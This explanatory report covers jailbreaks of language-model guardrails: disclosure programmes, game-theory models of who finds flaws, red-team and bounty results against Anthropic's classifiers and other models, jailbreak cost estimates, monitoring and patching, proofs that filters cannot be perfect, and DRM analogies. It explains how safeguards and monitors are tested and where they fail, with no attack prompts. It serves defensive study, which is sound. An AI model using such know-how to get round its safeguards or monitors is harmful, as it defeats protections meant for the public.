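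Anthropic's programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model is much more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have settled the timing with Anthropic. The company set it up after the US government reportedly cut off access to Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this outside pressure, more than the severity of the risk, explains why the rules for cybersecurity are looser than those for weapons. If so, the stricter rules may not be necessary for safety.

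Scholars who compare AI with security through obscurity often mean this kind of secrecy, not refusal training. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity" and What They Mean for Transparent AI* (Peter Hall, Olivia Mundahl and Sunoo Park, 2025) draws lessons for AI from the long argument over openness in computer security. Park and Park (2026) cite that paper in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* when they observe that AI companies now defend the secrecy of their models much as software vendors have long defended theirs. Zingg and colleagues, by contrast, think people have been too quick to apply the lessons of open-source software to language models, and that openness can help attackers more than defenders.

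### A model of who finds flaws first

Security experts mostly base their case against obscurity on experience. In-Uck Park of the University of Bristol and Sunoo Park of New York University set out to give that case a theoretical basis. They used game theory, the mathematics of how people choose when the result also depends on what others choose.

In their model, each person chooses one computer system to search for flaws. Well-meaning searchers report what they find so that the owner can fix it. Malicious searchers exploit or sell it, and they generally gain more from a find because a serious flaw can be worth a lot of money to criminals. Some systems are open and cost nothing to examine, while others are closed and cost something. Openness includes both publishing documentation and welcoming outside researchers, for example by paying for reports or promising not to sue.

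If several people examine the same system, the probability that searcher i is the first to find a flaw is

p_i = w(s_i) / Σ_j w(s_j)

Here s_i is the searcher's skill and w is a weight that increases with skill. The sum covers everyone examining that system, so each person's chance is their share of the total weight. Two equally skilled searchers each have a chance of one half, and a lone searcher is certain to succeed.

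Suppose there are two equally skilled searchers, one well-meaning and one malicious, and two systems, one open and one closed. A find is worth 3 to the well-meaning searcher and 10 to the malicious one. Examining the closed system costs 4. Their expected gains are:

| Searcher | Open, alone | Open, shared | Closed, alone | Closed, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-meaning | 3 | 1.5 | −1 | −2.5 |
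| Malicious | 10 | 5 | 6 | 1 |

The well-meaning searcher would lose by examining the closed system even if nobody else were there, so she chooses the open one. The malicious searcher can expect this. He would gain 5 on average by competing with her, but 6 by paying to have the closed system to himself, so he chooses the closed one. This is an equilibrium because neither could do better by switching. Secrecy keeps only the well-meaning searcher away from the closed system, so the malicious one finds the flaw there while she finds the flaw in the open system.

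If examining the closed system cost 6 instead, the malicious searcher would gain only 4 from it. He would compete for the open system, and nobody would examine the closed one. Secrecy can therefore work if it makes searching expensive enough, which in this example means a cost above 5, half of what the find is worth to him.

Park and Park's Lemma 1 applies to two searchers whose skills and intentions are private. If a malicious searcher values a find at no less than twice the cost of examining the closed system, then anyone who finds a flaw is more likely to be malicious in the closed system than in the open one. This is because a malicious searcher would examine the closed system whenever an equally skilled well-meaning one would, and at some skill levels only the malicious one would.

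Their first theorem allows for many searchers, whose number is uncertain and whose motivation varies. If there are enough of them, a well-meaning person is more likely to find the flaw first in the open system than in the closed one. A malicious person is more likely to find it first in the closed system, provided that very strong motivation is sufficiently more common among malicious searchers. As more people join, each person's chance of being first in the open system falls. Eventually somebody has enough to gain from the closed system to search it despite a high cost, so secrecy no longer keeps everyone away. A second theorem extends these results to many systems with different values and costs.

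The number of searchers needed is often small. Park and Park assumed that one searcher in five is malicious and calculated cautious upper limits for a range of cases. The lowest was 6 searchers, and most were below 100. The highest was 4,303, for a case where the closed system was expensive to examine, skills mattered a lot, and malicious searchers were barely more motivated than the others.

An older paper, *Gaming security by obscurity* (Pavlovic, 2011), is more favourable to obscurity. Pavlovic objects that security theory assumes attackers can discover any attack that exists, although real attackers have limited ingenuity as well as limited computing power. The theory also assumes that attackers can probe the system without the system learning about them. Pavlovic argues that defenders can gain by studying their attackers and adapting. An attacker needs only one weak point to get in,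 but the defender then gains the advantage, because the attacker has to hide every trace of himself and the defender needs to find only one.

This fits the monitoring of hosted models quite well. The developer can see every request and can keep secret which signs of misuse it looks for. Refusals gain less from this kind of secrecy, because an attacker finds out immediately whether the model has refused.

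### Where language models differ

Park and Park judge a system by who finds its flaws first. Their model does not cover what happens after the discovery. They assume that a well-meaning finder will report the flaw and so enable the owner to fix it. This assumption is the weakest one for language models.

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the safety address of xAI, now called SpaceXAI, with redacted evidence that the company's model would give instructions for a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply. SpaceXAI, Google DeepMind and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google's products have feedback buttons and a legal complaints form, but users can't describe a jailbreak method there or find out whether anyone has acted on their report. Even FAR.AI, which has contacts at many of the companies, finds that they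 listen but dispute how serious a problem is, set their own timetable, and don't promise to fix it.

In the invented example, suppose that only one report in five leads to a lasting fix. The well-meaning searcher still finds the open system's flaw first, but four times in five the flaw remains, and the malicious searcher loses nothing by finding it later. The open system is then safe only 20 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent if every report led to a lasting fix. It is still safer than the closed system, but by a much smaller margin.

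Poor repair also discourages people from searching. If the well-meaning searcher cares only about getting flaws fixed, a find is now worth 0.6 to her instead of 3. She would then give up if examining the open system reduced her payoff by even 1. Such a reduction is realistic for language models, because testing a model for harmful responses breaks the developers' usage rules, and legal protections for security researchers may not apply. Park and Park acknowledge that their result can fail when examining open systems reduces payoffs even slightly and the number of searchers is very large, although they expect it to hold for realistic numbers.

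AI tools now find software flaws faster than people can fix them, and the backlog is growing. Park and Park suggest that this could make reporting less rewarding for well-meaning searchers, which would strengthen their conclusion that closed systems attract the wrong people. That seems right about who finds flaws first. But a growing backlog also means that a flaw may remain dangerous long after a well-meaning person has reported it, so it matters less who finds it first.

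The model also assumes that opening a system only makes it easier to examine. But when a developer releases a language model's weights, it also loses control of how people use them. Zingg and colleagues conclude that openness favours the attacker here, even though defenders have learned much of what they know from research on open-weight models. They add that finding an attack now depends mainly on how much computing power someone will pay for, and that attackers may be willing to pay more because they benefit directly. Park and Park's result is therefore a better argument for publishing test results and welcoming reports than for releasing weights.

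Hosted models are only partly closed, because anyone with an account can try inputs. An attacker can therefore begin searching with little effort even though the weights are secret. Many of the remaining obstacles affect people who want to report what they find, since they may have to apply to a programme, sign an agreement and give up the right to publish. In the invented example, if the effort of examining the closed system counted as 1 instead of 4 for the malicious searcher, his net gain there would be 9 and he would have even more reason to choose it, while the well-meaning searcher would still stay away.

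Some people who find jailbreaks post them on social media instead of reporting them privately or exploiting them. This may push the developer to act, but it also gives everyone the method in the meantime. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think permanent non-disclosure agreements encourage this by leaving people to choose between silence and immediate publication. They propose an independent clearing house that would take reports, grade them by a common standard, warn every affected developer, and allow the finder to publish after a fixed period. CERT/CC, a coordination centre in the United States, has done similar work for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC, though developers still decide whether to act on them.

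## How well do guardrails hold when people attack them?

No developer has yet built a language model that withstands every attack, so testers measure a guardrail's work factor, which is the effort an attacker needs to defeat it. The best-protected hosted models have become much harder to defeat since 2024, but many others have improved little.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK's AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 leading models since November 2023. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, it found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, and the answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

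In the best-known result, an expert needed 10 minutes to defeat one unnamed model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, to defeat those of another released six months later. Developers guard against biological misuse more heavily than almost anything else. The institute attributes the increase to extra layers of protection at several companies, including better refusal training, real-time monitoring and quicker repair of known jailbreaks.

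The two times don't measure quite the same thing, though. The expert took 10 minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in the first model, and 7 hours to develop a new attack on the second. Part of the improvement may be that the second developer had fixed the known weaknesses.

The institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its expert to develop such an attack. It also warns that a model's compliance doesn't show that a novice could use the answer.

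Progress has been uneven across models and subjects. Basic jailbreaks that anyone can find worked on some very recent models, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak. The same model can also be strong on one subject and weak on another, because a developer may build a filter for biological weapons and nothing comparable for other harms. Davies (2025), a member of the institute, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that a jailbreak took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

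More capable models aren't reliably better at resisting attacks. When the institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attack in a public competition, the scores accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance. The effort a developer puts into its safeguards seems to matter much more.

For open-weight models the institute reports little progress, since anyone can cheaply strip out the trained refusals and switch off any additional filters.

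### Filters trained on a written list

The filters around Anthropic's models, called Constitutional Classifiers, are among the best-documented defences. Their "constitution" is a written list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content, separate from the document that describes Claude's values. It allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company turned the list into filters. Claude wrote many sample requests and responses for each category on the list. Anthropic then varied the samples by translating them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It trained one filter on the requests and another on the responses, and added harmless requests from a contractor to reduce false alarms. If a new kind of attack appears, Anthropic can revise the list and retrain the filters.

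Anthropic tested a prototype in a private bounty programme. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody found a single jailbreak that worked on all ten. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power to be practical.

An updated version of the filters needed much less computing power, adding 23.7 percent to what the model used without them. In Anthropic's automated test of 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts, 86 percent succeeded without the filters and 4.4 percent succeeded with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

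In February 2025 Anthropic also ran a public demonstration in which anyone could attack its filters for a week. Participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The filters held for five days, and then four participants got detailed answers to all eight. Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak. It considered a second case borderline because the participant had to supply parts of one answer and adapt the method to several questions. The other two used methods that were not general enough to count. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. It later attributed the universal jailbreak to its bug bounty programme, but the jailbreak came from the public demonstration.

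Participants in the demonstration spent roughly 3,700 hours on it, counting only the 339 who passed at least one question. That is not much more than the bounty participants spent. But the demonstration was easier in two ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although on a real product it could have fixed them as attacks came in.

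### The second generation

Further testing revealed two general kinds of attack that the 2025 filters handled badly, partly because they examined requests and responses separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic redesigned the system in stages. Anthropic first replaced the request filter with an "exchange classifier", which judges each response together with the request that prompted it. This worked better but took more computation, so Anthropic put a less demanding filter in front of it. In the final version, this first filter is the probe of the model's internal activity.

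Paid testers tried to get each system to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever one attack got answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. The first row of the table shows a later implementation of the 2025 design.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per thousand attempts | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused |
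|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The extra computation needed to run the guardrail fell from 23.7 percent in 2025 to about 1 percent. Anthropic ran it alongside real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month starting in December 2025, and it would have refused one request in 2,000.

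The gain in robustness is less certain, because the testers found so few vulnerabilities. If the final system had been as weak as the 2025 design, they would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts. Assuming the discoveries were independent, they would still have found one or none about 12 percent of the time. The final system is probably stronger, but these figures alone don't establish that it is almost four times as strong.

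In an estimated 1,736 hours, the testers found no universal jailbreak of the final system, defined as a single method that gets it to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. After 30 hours, one tester found a method that came close enough to count as a high-risk vulnerability. An attacker who needs only one answer doesn't need a universal jailbreak.

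These testers may also have missed attacks that other people, or people with different tools, could find. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that the paid testers found no universal jailbreak of the two-stage system, but that experts working outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Jailbreaks can also make a model less competent, which limits their value to attackers, and Anthropic has sometimes found this reassuring. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74 percent on a hard set of science questions, but it scored 49 and 32 percent under two attacks. The researchers cautioned that the loss varied and that attackers could probably find methods that did less damage. Such methods now seem to exist. According to PulseAugur's *Advanced jailbreaks show minimal capability loss in frontier AI models*, a summary on a news aggregator, Zhu, Wang and colleagues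 found in 2026 that the most sophisticated jailbreaks of leading models reduced the models' ability very little.

### The price of a jailbreak in 2026

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When software searches for jailbreaks, expert hours become a less useful measure of work factor, and the cost of running the search matters more.

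FAR.AI, the testing non-profit, now estimates that cost in dollars. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), it broke known jailbreaks into components and built a tool that recombined them automatically. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models under the same conditions. It counted a jailbreak as universal only if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject, such as biology or cybersecurity.

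Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were cheap to defeat. An attack on Grok that worked in every subject cost $58 to develop, and one limited to cybersecurity cost $24. Defeating Gemini cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tool would cost more than $14,000. It said this was not "a certificate of safety". The tool imitates an attacker who makes little effort, and on some models an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks as the tool did.

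According to FAR.AI, every weakness it found involves a known class of attack that other developers already defend against. The weaker models could therefore be much better defended without any scientific advance. Until then, an attacker can choose the least protected model that is capable enough, so even an expensive safeguard on one product gives the public limited protection.

OpenAI has since reported that its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents these figures as evidence of better refusal training. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score is therefore compatible with its good result on the leaderboard, where the filters around the model may have stopped attacks that got past its refusals.

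In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of Fable 5.1. That finding depends on how the company grades jailbreaks, and its severity framework is still an early draft. Claims of successful jailbreaks also need checking. The trade publication SecurityWeek reported that after a researcher presented examples of an alleged Fable 5 jailbreak, Anthropic said that some of the text hadn't come from that model and that the rest was general information that was already public.

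### Monitoring, bans and patches

Most of these tests measure how well a fixed set of safeguards resists attack, but the developer of a hosted model can also respond during an attack.

Monitoring gives attackers more to lose from failed attempts. Suppose an attacker draws at random from attacks like those in Anthropic's automated test, where 4.4 percent got through. The attacker will need about 23 attempts on average to get one success. Without monitoring, the 22 failures waste only a little time. If the developer monitors use, most of those failures set off a filter and leave a record, and the developer can investigate or ban the account long before the twenty-third attempt. A banned attacker has to open another account, which takes longer if the developer checks identities.

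OpenAI also uses these records to adjust how its models behave. It has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more kinds of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk, including some requests that have both harmful and legitimate uses. This lets OpenAI be strict with a few people without making the model less useful to everyone else, although a security researcher flagged by mistake will get worse service.

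Monitoring works less well against someone who copies a working jailbreak, because the copier leaves no string of failed attempts and the jailbreak defeats the filter that should have raised an alarm. To catch the copier, the developer needs another check, such as a slower analysis of stored conversations. OpenAI includes this kind of offline detection among its safeguards. After the alleged Fable 5 jailbreak, Anthropic reviewed recent use of the model and said it found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content.

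Patches are the main defence against copied jailbreaks, because they shorten the time for which a known jailbreak is useful. A developer can learn of one from its own monitoring, a bounty programme or an internet forum, then add it to the training data for the filters. OpenAI also tests each new model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that old weaknesses haven't returned. These measures limit how many people can reuse a method, but they don't change how long the first attacker needs to find a new one.

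### Could anyone prove that a filter will hold?

Testing can show only that the testers didn't find an attack in the time they had. A mathematical proof could in principle cover every possible attack, but two groups of researchers have proved that no such guarantee is possible for some kinds of filter.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) studies filters that judge a text by its meaning. It describes such a filter as a function f and the permitted texts as a set P. If a text x is in P, then f(x) = x and the user receives it unchanged. Otherwise the filter replaces it with a text from P, such as a refusal.

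Glukhov and colleagues' first result concerns computer programs, which language models can write. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no general procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. So no filter can correctly sort every program into permitted and forbidden by what it does. They acknowledge that the theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory and so doesn't strictly apply to real machines, but they cite the long struggle to detect computer viruses as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too.

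Their second result applies to texts of limited length and relies on three assumptions:

- A forbidden text is still forbidden in disguise if the recipient can undo the disguise.
- The model can apply any reversible disguise that the user describes.
- The filter sees only the model's output and doesn't know which disguises the user can undo.

Under these assumptions, the filter must either block everything or allow everything, because any output could be a disguised version of something forbidden.

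This severe conclusion follows from demanding certainty. A developer who can tolerate some mistakes can block responses that look disguised and allow ordinary prose, with little effect on most users. The second result also doesn't strictly apply to filters that check the request as well as the response, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. But even these filters can miss harm if they check one conversation at a time, because harmless answers from separate conversations can add up to something harmful. The user then has to know how to combine them, which a novice may not.

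Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, based their results on cryptography. Their main theorem is about filters that screen requests to an untrusted model. The designers can try out the model while training the filter, but the filter cannot access the model's weights when in use. It must run much faster than the model and accept almost all innocent requests, which come from a source that produces many different ones.

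The researchers proved that for any such source, there is some model and some way of generating harmful requests, about as quickly as innocent ones, for which no filter of this kind can tell the two apart. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to set but take a chosen amount of computing time to solve, even with many processors working at once. Cryptographers generally believe they exist, but nobody has proved it.

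Four further theorems change the conditions:

- If the model and the attacker share a secret key, no filter that runs in a practical amount of time (polynomial time, in the technical sense) can recognise the harmful requests. This needs only the weaker assumption that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.
- The same holds if the model has a public key that everyone knows, including the filter, assuming that public-key encryption is possible.
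- For any model, there is another of similar speed and a standard of harm such that no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful responses from the first model's safe ones, even if the filter uses more computing than the model. This again assumes time-lock puzzles.
- Filters that may rewrite a request instead of merely blocking it can also fail, if there are hidden marks in text that survive the kinds of rewriting allowed.

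All five theorems show that some model defeats the filters, not that every model does or that any model now in use does. Ball and colleagues accept that the models in their proofs are contrived, but they reply that attacks which once looked artificial have later caused real damage, such as the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. This is a good reason not to rely on filters alone, but a developer can't use it to estimate how likely a filter is to fail on an ordinary model.

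The theorem about responses matters only where harm is hard to recognise. It is not an obstacle when a filter can easily tell a harmful answer from a safe one, as it often can with explicit instructions for a known weapon. A business plan with subtly harmful consequences is a more worrying case.

The main theorem describes a real difficulty, because developers want filters that need much less compute than the models they guard. The UK AI Security Institute has observed that a more capable model can be easier to attack if a weaker filter can't follow the conversation. The theorem would not apply to a filter as powerful as the model, but Ball and colleagues ask why anyone with a trustworthy system that powerful would still need the untrusted one.

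A filter can also use the model's internal computations, as Anthropic's probe does, and the theorems don't rule this out. The probe needs almost no extra compute because the model has already done the heavy computation, so a small filter needn't be as limited as the theorem assumes. Nobody has proved that the probe will hold either, and Glukhov and colleagues expected such guarantees to be hard to prove.

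One recommendation is to treat misuse as a security problem. Access control and monitoring don't depend on recognising every harmful text. A developer could also restrict a model to pre-approved requests and responses, which would give much stronger assurance but make the model far less useful.

### Stating strength as time

Without a proof, a developer can still argue that getting past the safeguards takes more effort than most attackers will make. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how to set out such an argument. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The paper's example concerns a hypothetical hosted model and novice attackers with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

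Experts write a set of requests that represents what an attacker would need to know. A team of testers then tries to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each tester has completed after a given time. Actual bans would interrupt this work, so the developer tells testers when they would have been banned and adds the time it would take to get a new account, which a separate team measures.

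The next step is to convert the delay into risk. The expected damage per year is

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage if one succeeds. The function f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t. The developer calculates R for a world without the model and again for a world with the safeguarded model. The difference is the risk that the model adds, which the researchers call its uplift.

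Safeguards reduce R by making the same progress take longer. Suppose that an attacker could make Q requests a week to an unprotected model, so that r requests would take r/Q weeks. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes E(r) extra weeks, then

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

In an invented example, 20 people a year attempt some attack. With an unprotected model, anyone who persists for 10 weeks has a 10 percent chance of success, and half of them persist that long. The expected number of successes is 20 × 0.5 × 0.1, or one a year. Suppose safeguards add 20 weeks to the time required, and only one attacker in 20 would persist for 30 weeks. The expected number falls to 0.1 a year. If there would have been 0.05 successes a year without any AI, the safeguards have cut the model's contribution from 0.95 a year to 0.05.

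The 20 extra weeks may disappear if somebody publishes a universal jailbreak. The risk doesn't jump immediately, since attackers still need time for the rest of the work. Clymer and colleagues simulated this with illustrative numbers, and the risk took three months to exceed their chosen limit. Their hypothetical developer promises to correct any dangerous weakness within one month by improving the safeguards or, if necessary, restricting access to the model. It keeps testing after release and buys jailbreaks on the black market when they become cheap enough for a novice.

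This approach suits attacks that take weeks and require many requests. It works badly if an attacker needs only a few answers, or if the harm could follow within days, because the developer wouldn't have time to react. The researchers call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Cautious estimates can compensate for the uncertainty, but overly cautious ones will raise false alarms and burden developers.

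The published test results look less reassuring under this model. An attempt counts only if the attacker spends more than two weeks on it, so 7 hours of extra work would hardly discourage an expert. A novice in this sense might also be able to afford $14,000, FAR.AI's lower estimate for the strongest models. The case for those safeguards therefore depends on novices being much slower than experts, and on monitoring, bans and patches adding delays that the tests left out.

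Developers don't yet report their results in a form that shows how well guardrails hold under attack. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them between models. It recommends that developers publish how easily testers can bypass their safeguards and how well the model performs after a bypass. It also recommends separate results for each version of a product, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.

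Even a safeguard that eventually fails can be worthwhile. The price of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so a dangerous ability that only a few companies can offer today will later be available from many, some with weak safeguards or none. The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong protection on the leading models can delay widespread misuse and give society an "adaptation buffer". During that time, defenders can use the same abilities, for example to find and fix software weaknesses before attackers have cheap tools to exploit them.

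## What happened to copy protection and software licence locks?

Digital rights management (DRM) is technology that controls what buyers can do with a work once they have a copy. Film studios, record labels and software companies have sold DRM-protected products to the public for decades. Hackers broke most of the DRM systems, some within weeks, but several were still worth what companies paid for them.

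### The customer is also the attacker

Encryption usually protects a sender and a receiver, who have the key, from an eavesdropper, who doesn't. But a film studio wants to stop buyers from copying a film they must be able to watch. The buyer's player therefore has to hold both the encrypted film and the key that unlocks it. The studio can only hide the key inside the player, so this key is much like the fixed keys that MITRE lists as a weakness.

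According to *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft engineers, a DRM system has to stop the buyer from removing the encryption and passing the file on, cloning the system onto another machine, breaking the rules in the licence, or separating those rules from the file. It has to do this on a machine that the buyer owns and can examine for as long as they like.

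Even if the key were perfectly hidden, viewers could still copy a film by recording the pictures and sound as it played. Biddle and colleagues pointed out that cable and satellite subscribers could use equipment costing about $100 to record and share whatever they had paid to watch.

### Four locks on films and music

DVDs went on sale in Japan in late 1996 and in the United States the next year. Most films on them used an encryption scheme called the Content Scramble System (CSS). Its designers kept the method secret and used 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion possibilities, few enough for a computer to search. In October 1999, about three years after the first DVDs went on sale, a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, and two people he knew only online released a program that unlocked the discs. The industry couldn't replace CSS without making discs that existing players couldn't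 play.

Biddle and colleagues noted that CSS was broken very soon after better compression, larger disks and faster connections had made it practical to share films. It may therefore have lasted three years as much because few people were interested in breaking it as because it was strong. They also noted that DVDs with CSS sold far better than the industry had hoped.

The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of record labels and technology companies, wanted to put watermarks in music, inaudible marks that players would detect and obey. In September 2000 it released samples of its candidate technologies and offered up to $10,000 to anyone who could defeat one within about three weeks. A team led by Ed Felten, a critic of secret designs, reported that it had defeated all four watermarks. SDMI disputed some of this, but in May 2001 it suspended its work without agreeing on a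 technology.

Biddle and colleagues thought that any scheme that relied on detectors in players would fail. Consumers would prefer a player without a detector because it would play more. Detectors would also need a secret key, typically the same one in each. Once that key leaked, the detectors would be useless within days, although people expect to keep their equipment for years. Biddle and colleagues were less pessimistic about fingerprints, marks that identify the buyer of each copy so that the publisher can trace a leak. Only the publisher needs to know how to read a fingerprint, so no secret has to go into millions of homes. But buyers who pool their copies can damage the marks, and marking each copy individually costs money.

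AACS, the copy protection system for HD DVD and Blu-ray, the successors to DVD, was designed to cope with leaks. It launched in 2006 with 128-bit keys and a published specification. If the keys from one player leaked, the licensing body could issue new discs that would not play with those keys but still worked in other players. Hackers were unlocking individual films by the turn of the year, and in February 2007 one found a key that worked on every disc released so far. The licensing body replaced it on discs due out in May, but hackers had the new key before those discs went on general sale. The body's lawyers had also ordered websites to take down the old key, and annoyed internet users responded by posting it on hundreds of thousands of pages.

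AACS met Kerckhoffs's requirement that a key's owner be able to change it. But each new key had to be stored in players that customers owned, so attackers had to find the new key, but it was still within their reach.

The last of the four locks, Intel's HDCP, encrypts video on the cable between a player and a television, using keys that the licensing company derives for each device from one master key. If a device's keys leaked, the company could blacklist them. In 2001, a year after the first specification, cryptographers warned that anyone with the keys from about 40 devices could work out the master key. Someone posted the master key anonymously on the internet in September 2010, and Intel confirmed that it was genuine. Blacklisting was then pointless, because anyone with the master key could make new device keys. Intel said that pirates would have to build their own chips to exploit it,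 and threatened to sue anyone who did. The scheme had lasted nine years after the warning, probably because pirates could already copy the same films more easily from the discs.

### Why one unlocked copy is enough

Very few people can break locks like these, but Biddle and colleagues explained why that hardly helps the seller. They called all the ways people share copied files the "darknet", from swapping floppy disks to peer-to-peer networks. They assumed that some users will always manage to copy a widely distributed work, that people will copy what interests them if they can, and that they have fast connections to one another. One unlocked copy can then reach everyone who wants it, including people with no technical skill.

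The arithmetic is harsh. If each of N buyers independently has a probability p of unlocking a work, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If one buyer in 100,000 has the skill and patience to unlock a film, and a million people buy it, the probability that at least one of them unlocks it is about 99.995 percent. If the studio strengthens the lock so that only one buyer in a million can unlock it, the probability is still 63 percent.

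People can share methods of breaking copy protection as well as the unlocked films. Biddle and colleagues called a system "break once, break everywhere" if what an attacker learns from one player lets everybody else unlock theirs, and CSS was their prime example. A system that resists this is better, but by less than one might expect, because anyone who unlocks a film can share it with people who then don't need to break anything themselves.

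A lock's effectiveness therefore depends on how fast copies travel. Even a sophisticated lock would be ineffective if sharing were instant and universal. If people could share only within small, isolated groups, a poor lock would work well, because someone in each group would have to break it. As a result, lawyers had done more to slow copying than engineers had. Napster, the service that made music sharing popular in 1999, left the songs on its users' computers but kept a central index, so the courts could order it to block searches. Later networks had no central index, but most of their files still came from a tiny fraction of users, who weren't anonymous.

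The argument applies to goods that thousands or millions of practically anonymous people can buy. Biddle and colleagues excluded military, industrial and personal secrets, because their owners don't normally distribute them so widely.

### Serial numbers, dongles and activation

Software companies have a somewhat easier task than film studios because they don't mind if people see a program's output, as long as only paying customers can run it.

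The simplest licence lock is a serial number that the buyer types in during installation. The program checks whether the number fits a pattern. But one customer's number works for everybody, and every copy contains the rule for recognising a valid number, so serial numbers serve mainly as a reminder to honest people to pay.

A dongle is a small device that plugs into the computer, and the program won't run without it. Copying a dongle is much harder than copying a number. But if the program only checks that the dongle is present, someone can alter the program to skip the check. The seller gets better protection if the dongle does part of the program's work, because a copy without it is then incomplete. Dongles also annoy customers. Biddle and colleagues reported that programs with dongles lost sales to unprotected competitors and to their own hacked versions, and that some users refused to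 upgrade to a copy-protected version.

Online activation ties a licence to particular machines. The program sends its serial number and an identifier for the computer to the seller, whose server approves only a limited number of machines. Microsoft brought this to the mass market with Office XP and Windows XP in 2001. Microsoft exempted copies for large organisations, which had thousands of computers to set up. A serial number for one of those copies was circulating before Windows XP reached the shops. The first major update to Windows XP, released in 2002, would not install on copies with that number.

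A program stays tied to one machine only if nobody can fake the machine's identity or alter the code that checks it. Biddle and colleagues thought this was more achievable than locking a film, because the code has to be hard to change but doesn't have to hide any secrets. But they observed that hackers had broken every software lock used until then. Sellers of business software suffered less, because companies mostly try to obey the law and check their own networks for illicit copies.

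### Can a program hide what it contains?

All these locks would be stronger if a seller could scramble a program so thoroughly that its owner could run it but learn nothing else from it. Computer scientists call this obfuscation, and software protection was one of the uses they hoped for. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010, the full version of a 2001 paper) that no general method can do it perfectly.

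A perfect obfuscator O would turn a program P into a new program O(P) that does the same thing and isn't much larger or slower. O(P) would also be a "virtual black box", meaning that anything someone could efficiently work out from its code, they could also work out just by choosing inputs for P and looking at the outputs.

The proof constructs a program for which this is impossible. Its main idea needs two long random secrets, a and b, and two small programs:

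- C outputs b if its input is a, and otherwise outputs 0.
- D takes another program as its input, runs it on a, and outputs 1 if the result is b and 0 if it isn't.

Someone who can only send inputs to C and D would have to guess a to tell C from a program that always outputs 0. If a is 128 bits long, a million guesses will succeed with a probability of about 3 in 10³³. But someone who has the scrambled code of C can give it to D, which will output 1 for C and 0 for the program that always outputs 0. Scrambling can't prevent this, because the scrambled version of C must still do what C does. The full proof combines C and D into one program and also covers several weaker kinds of obfuscator.

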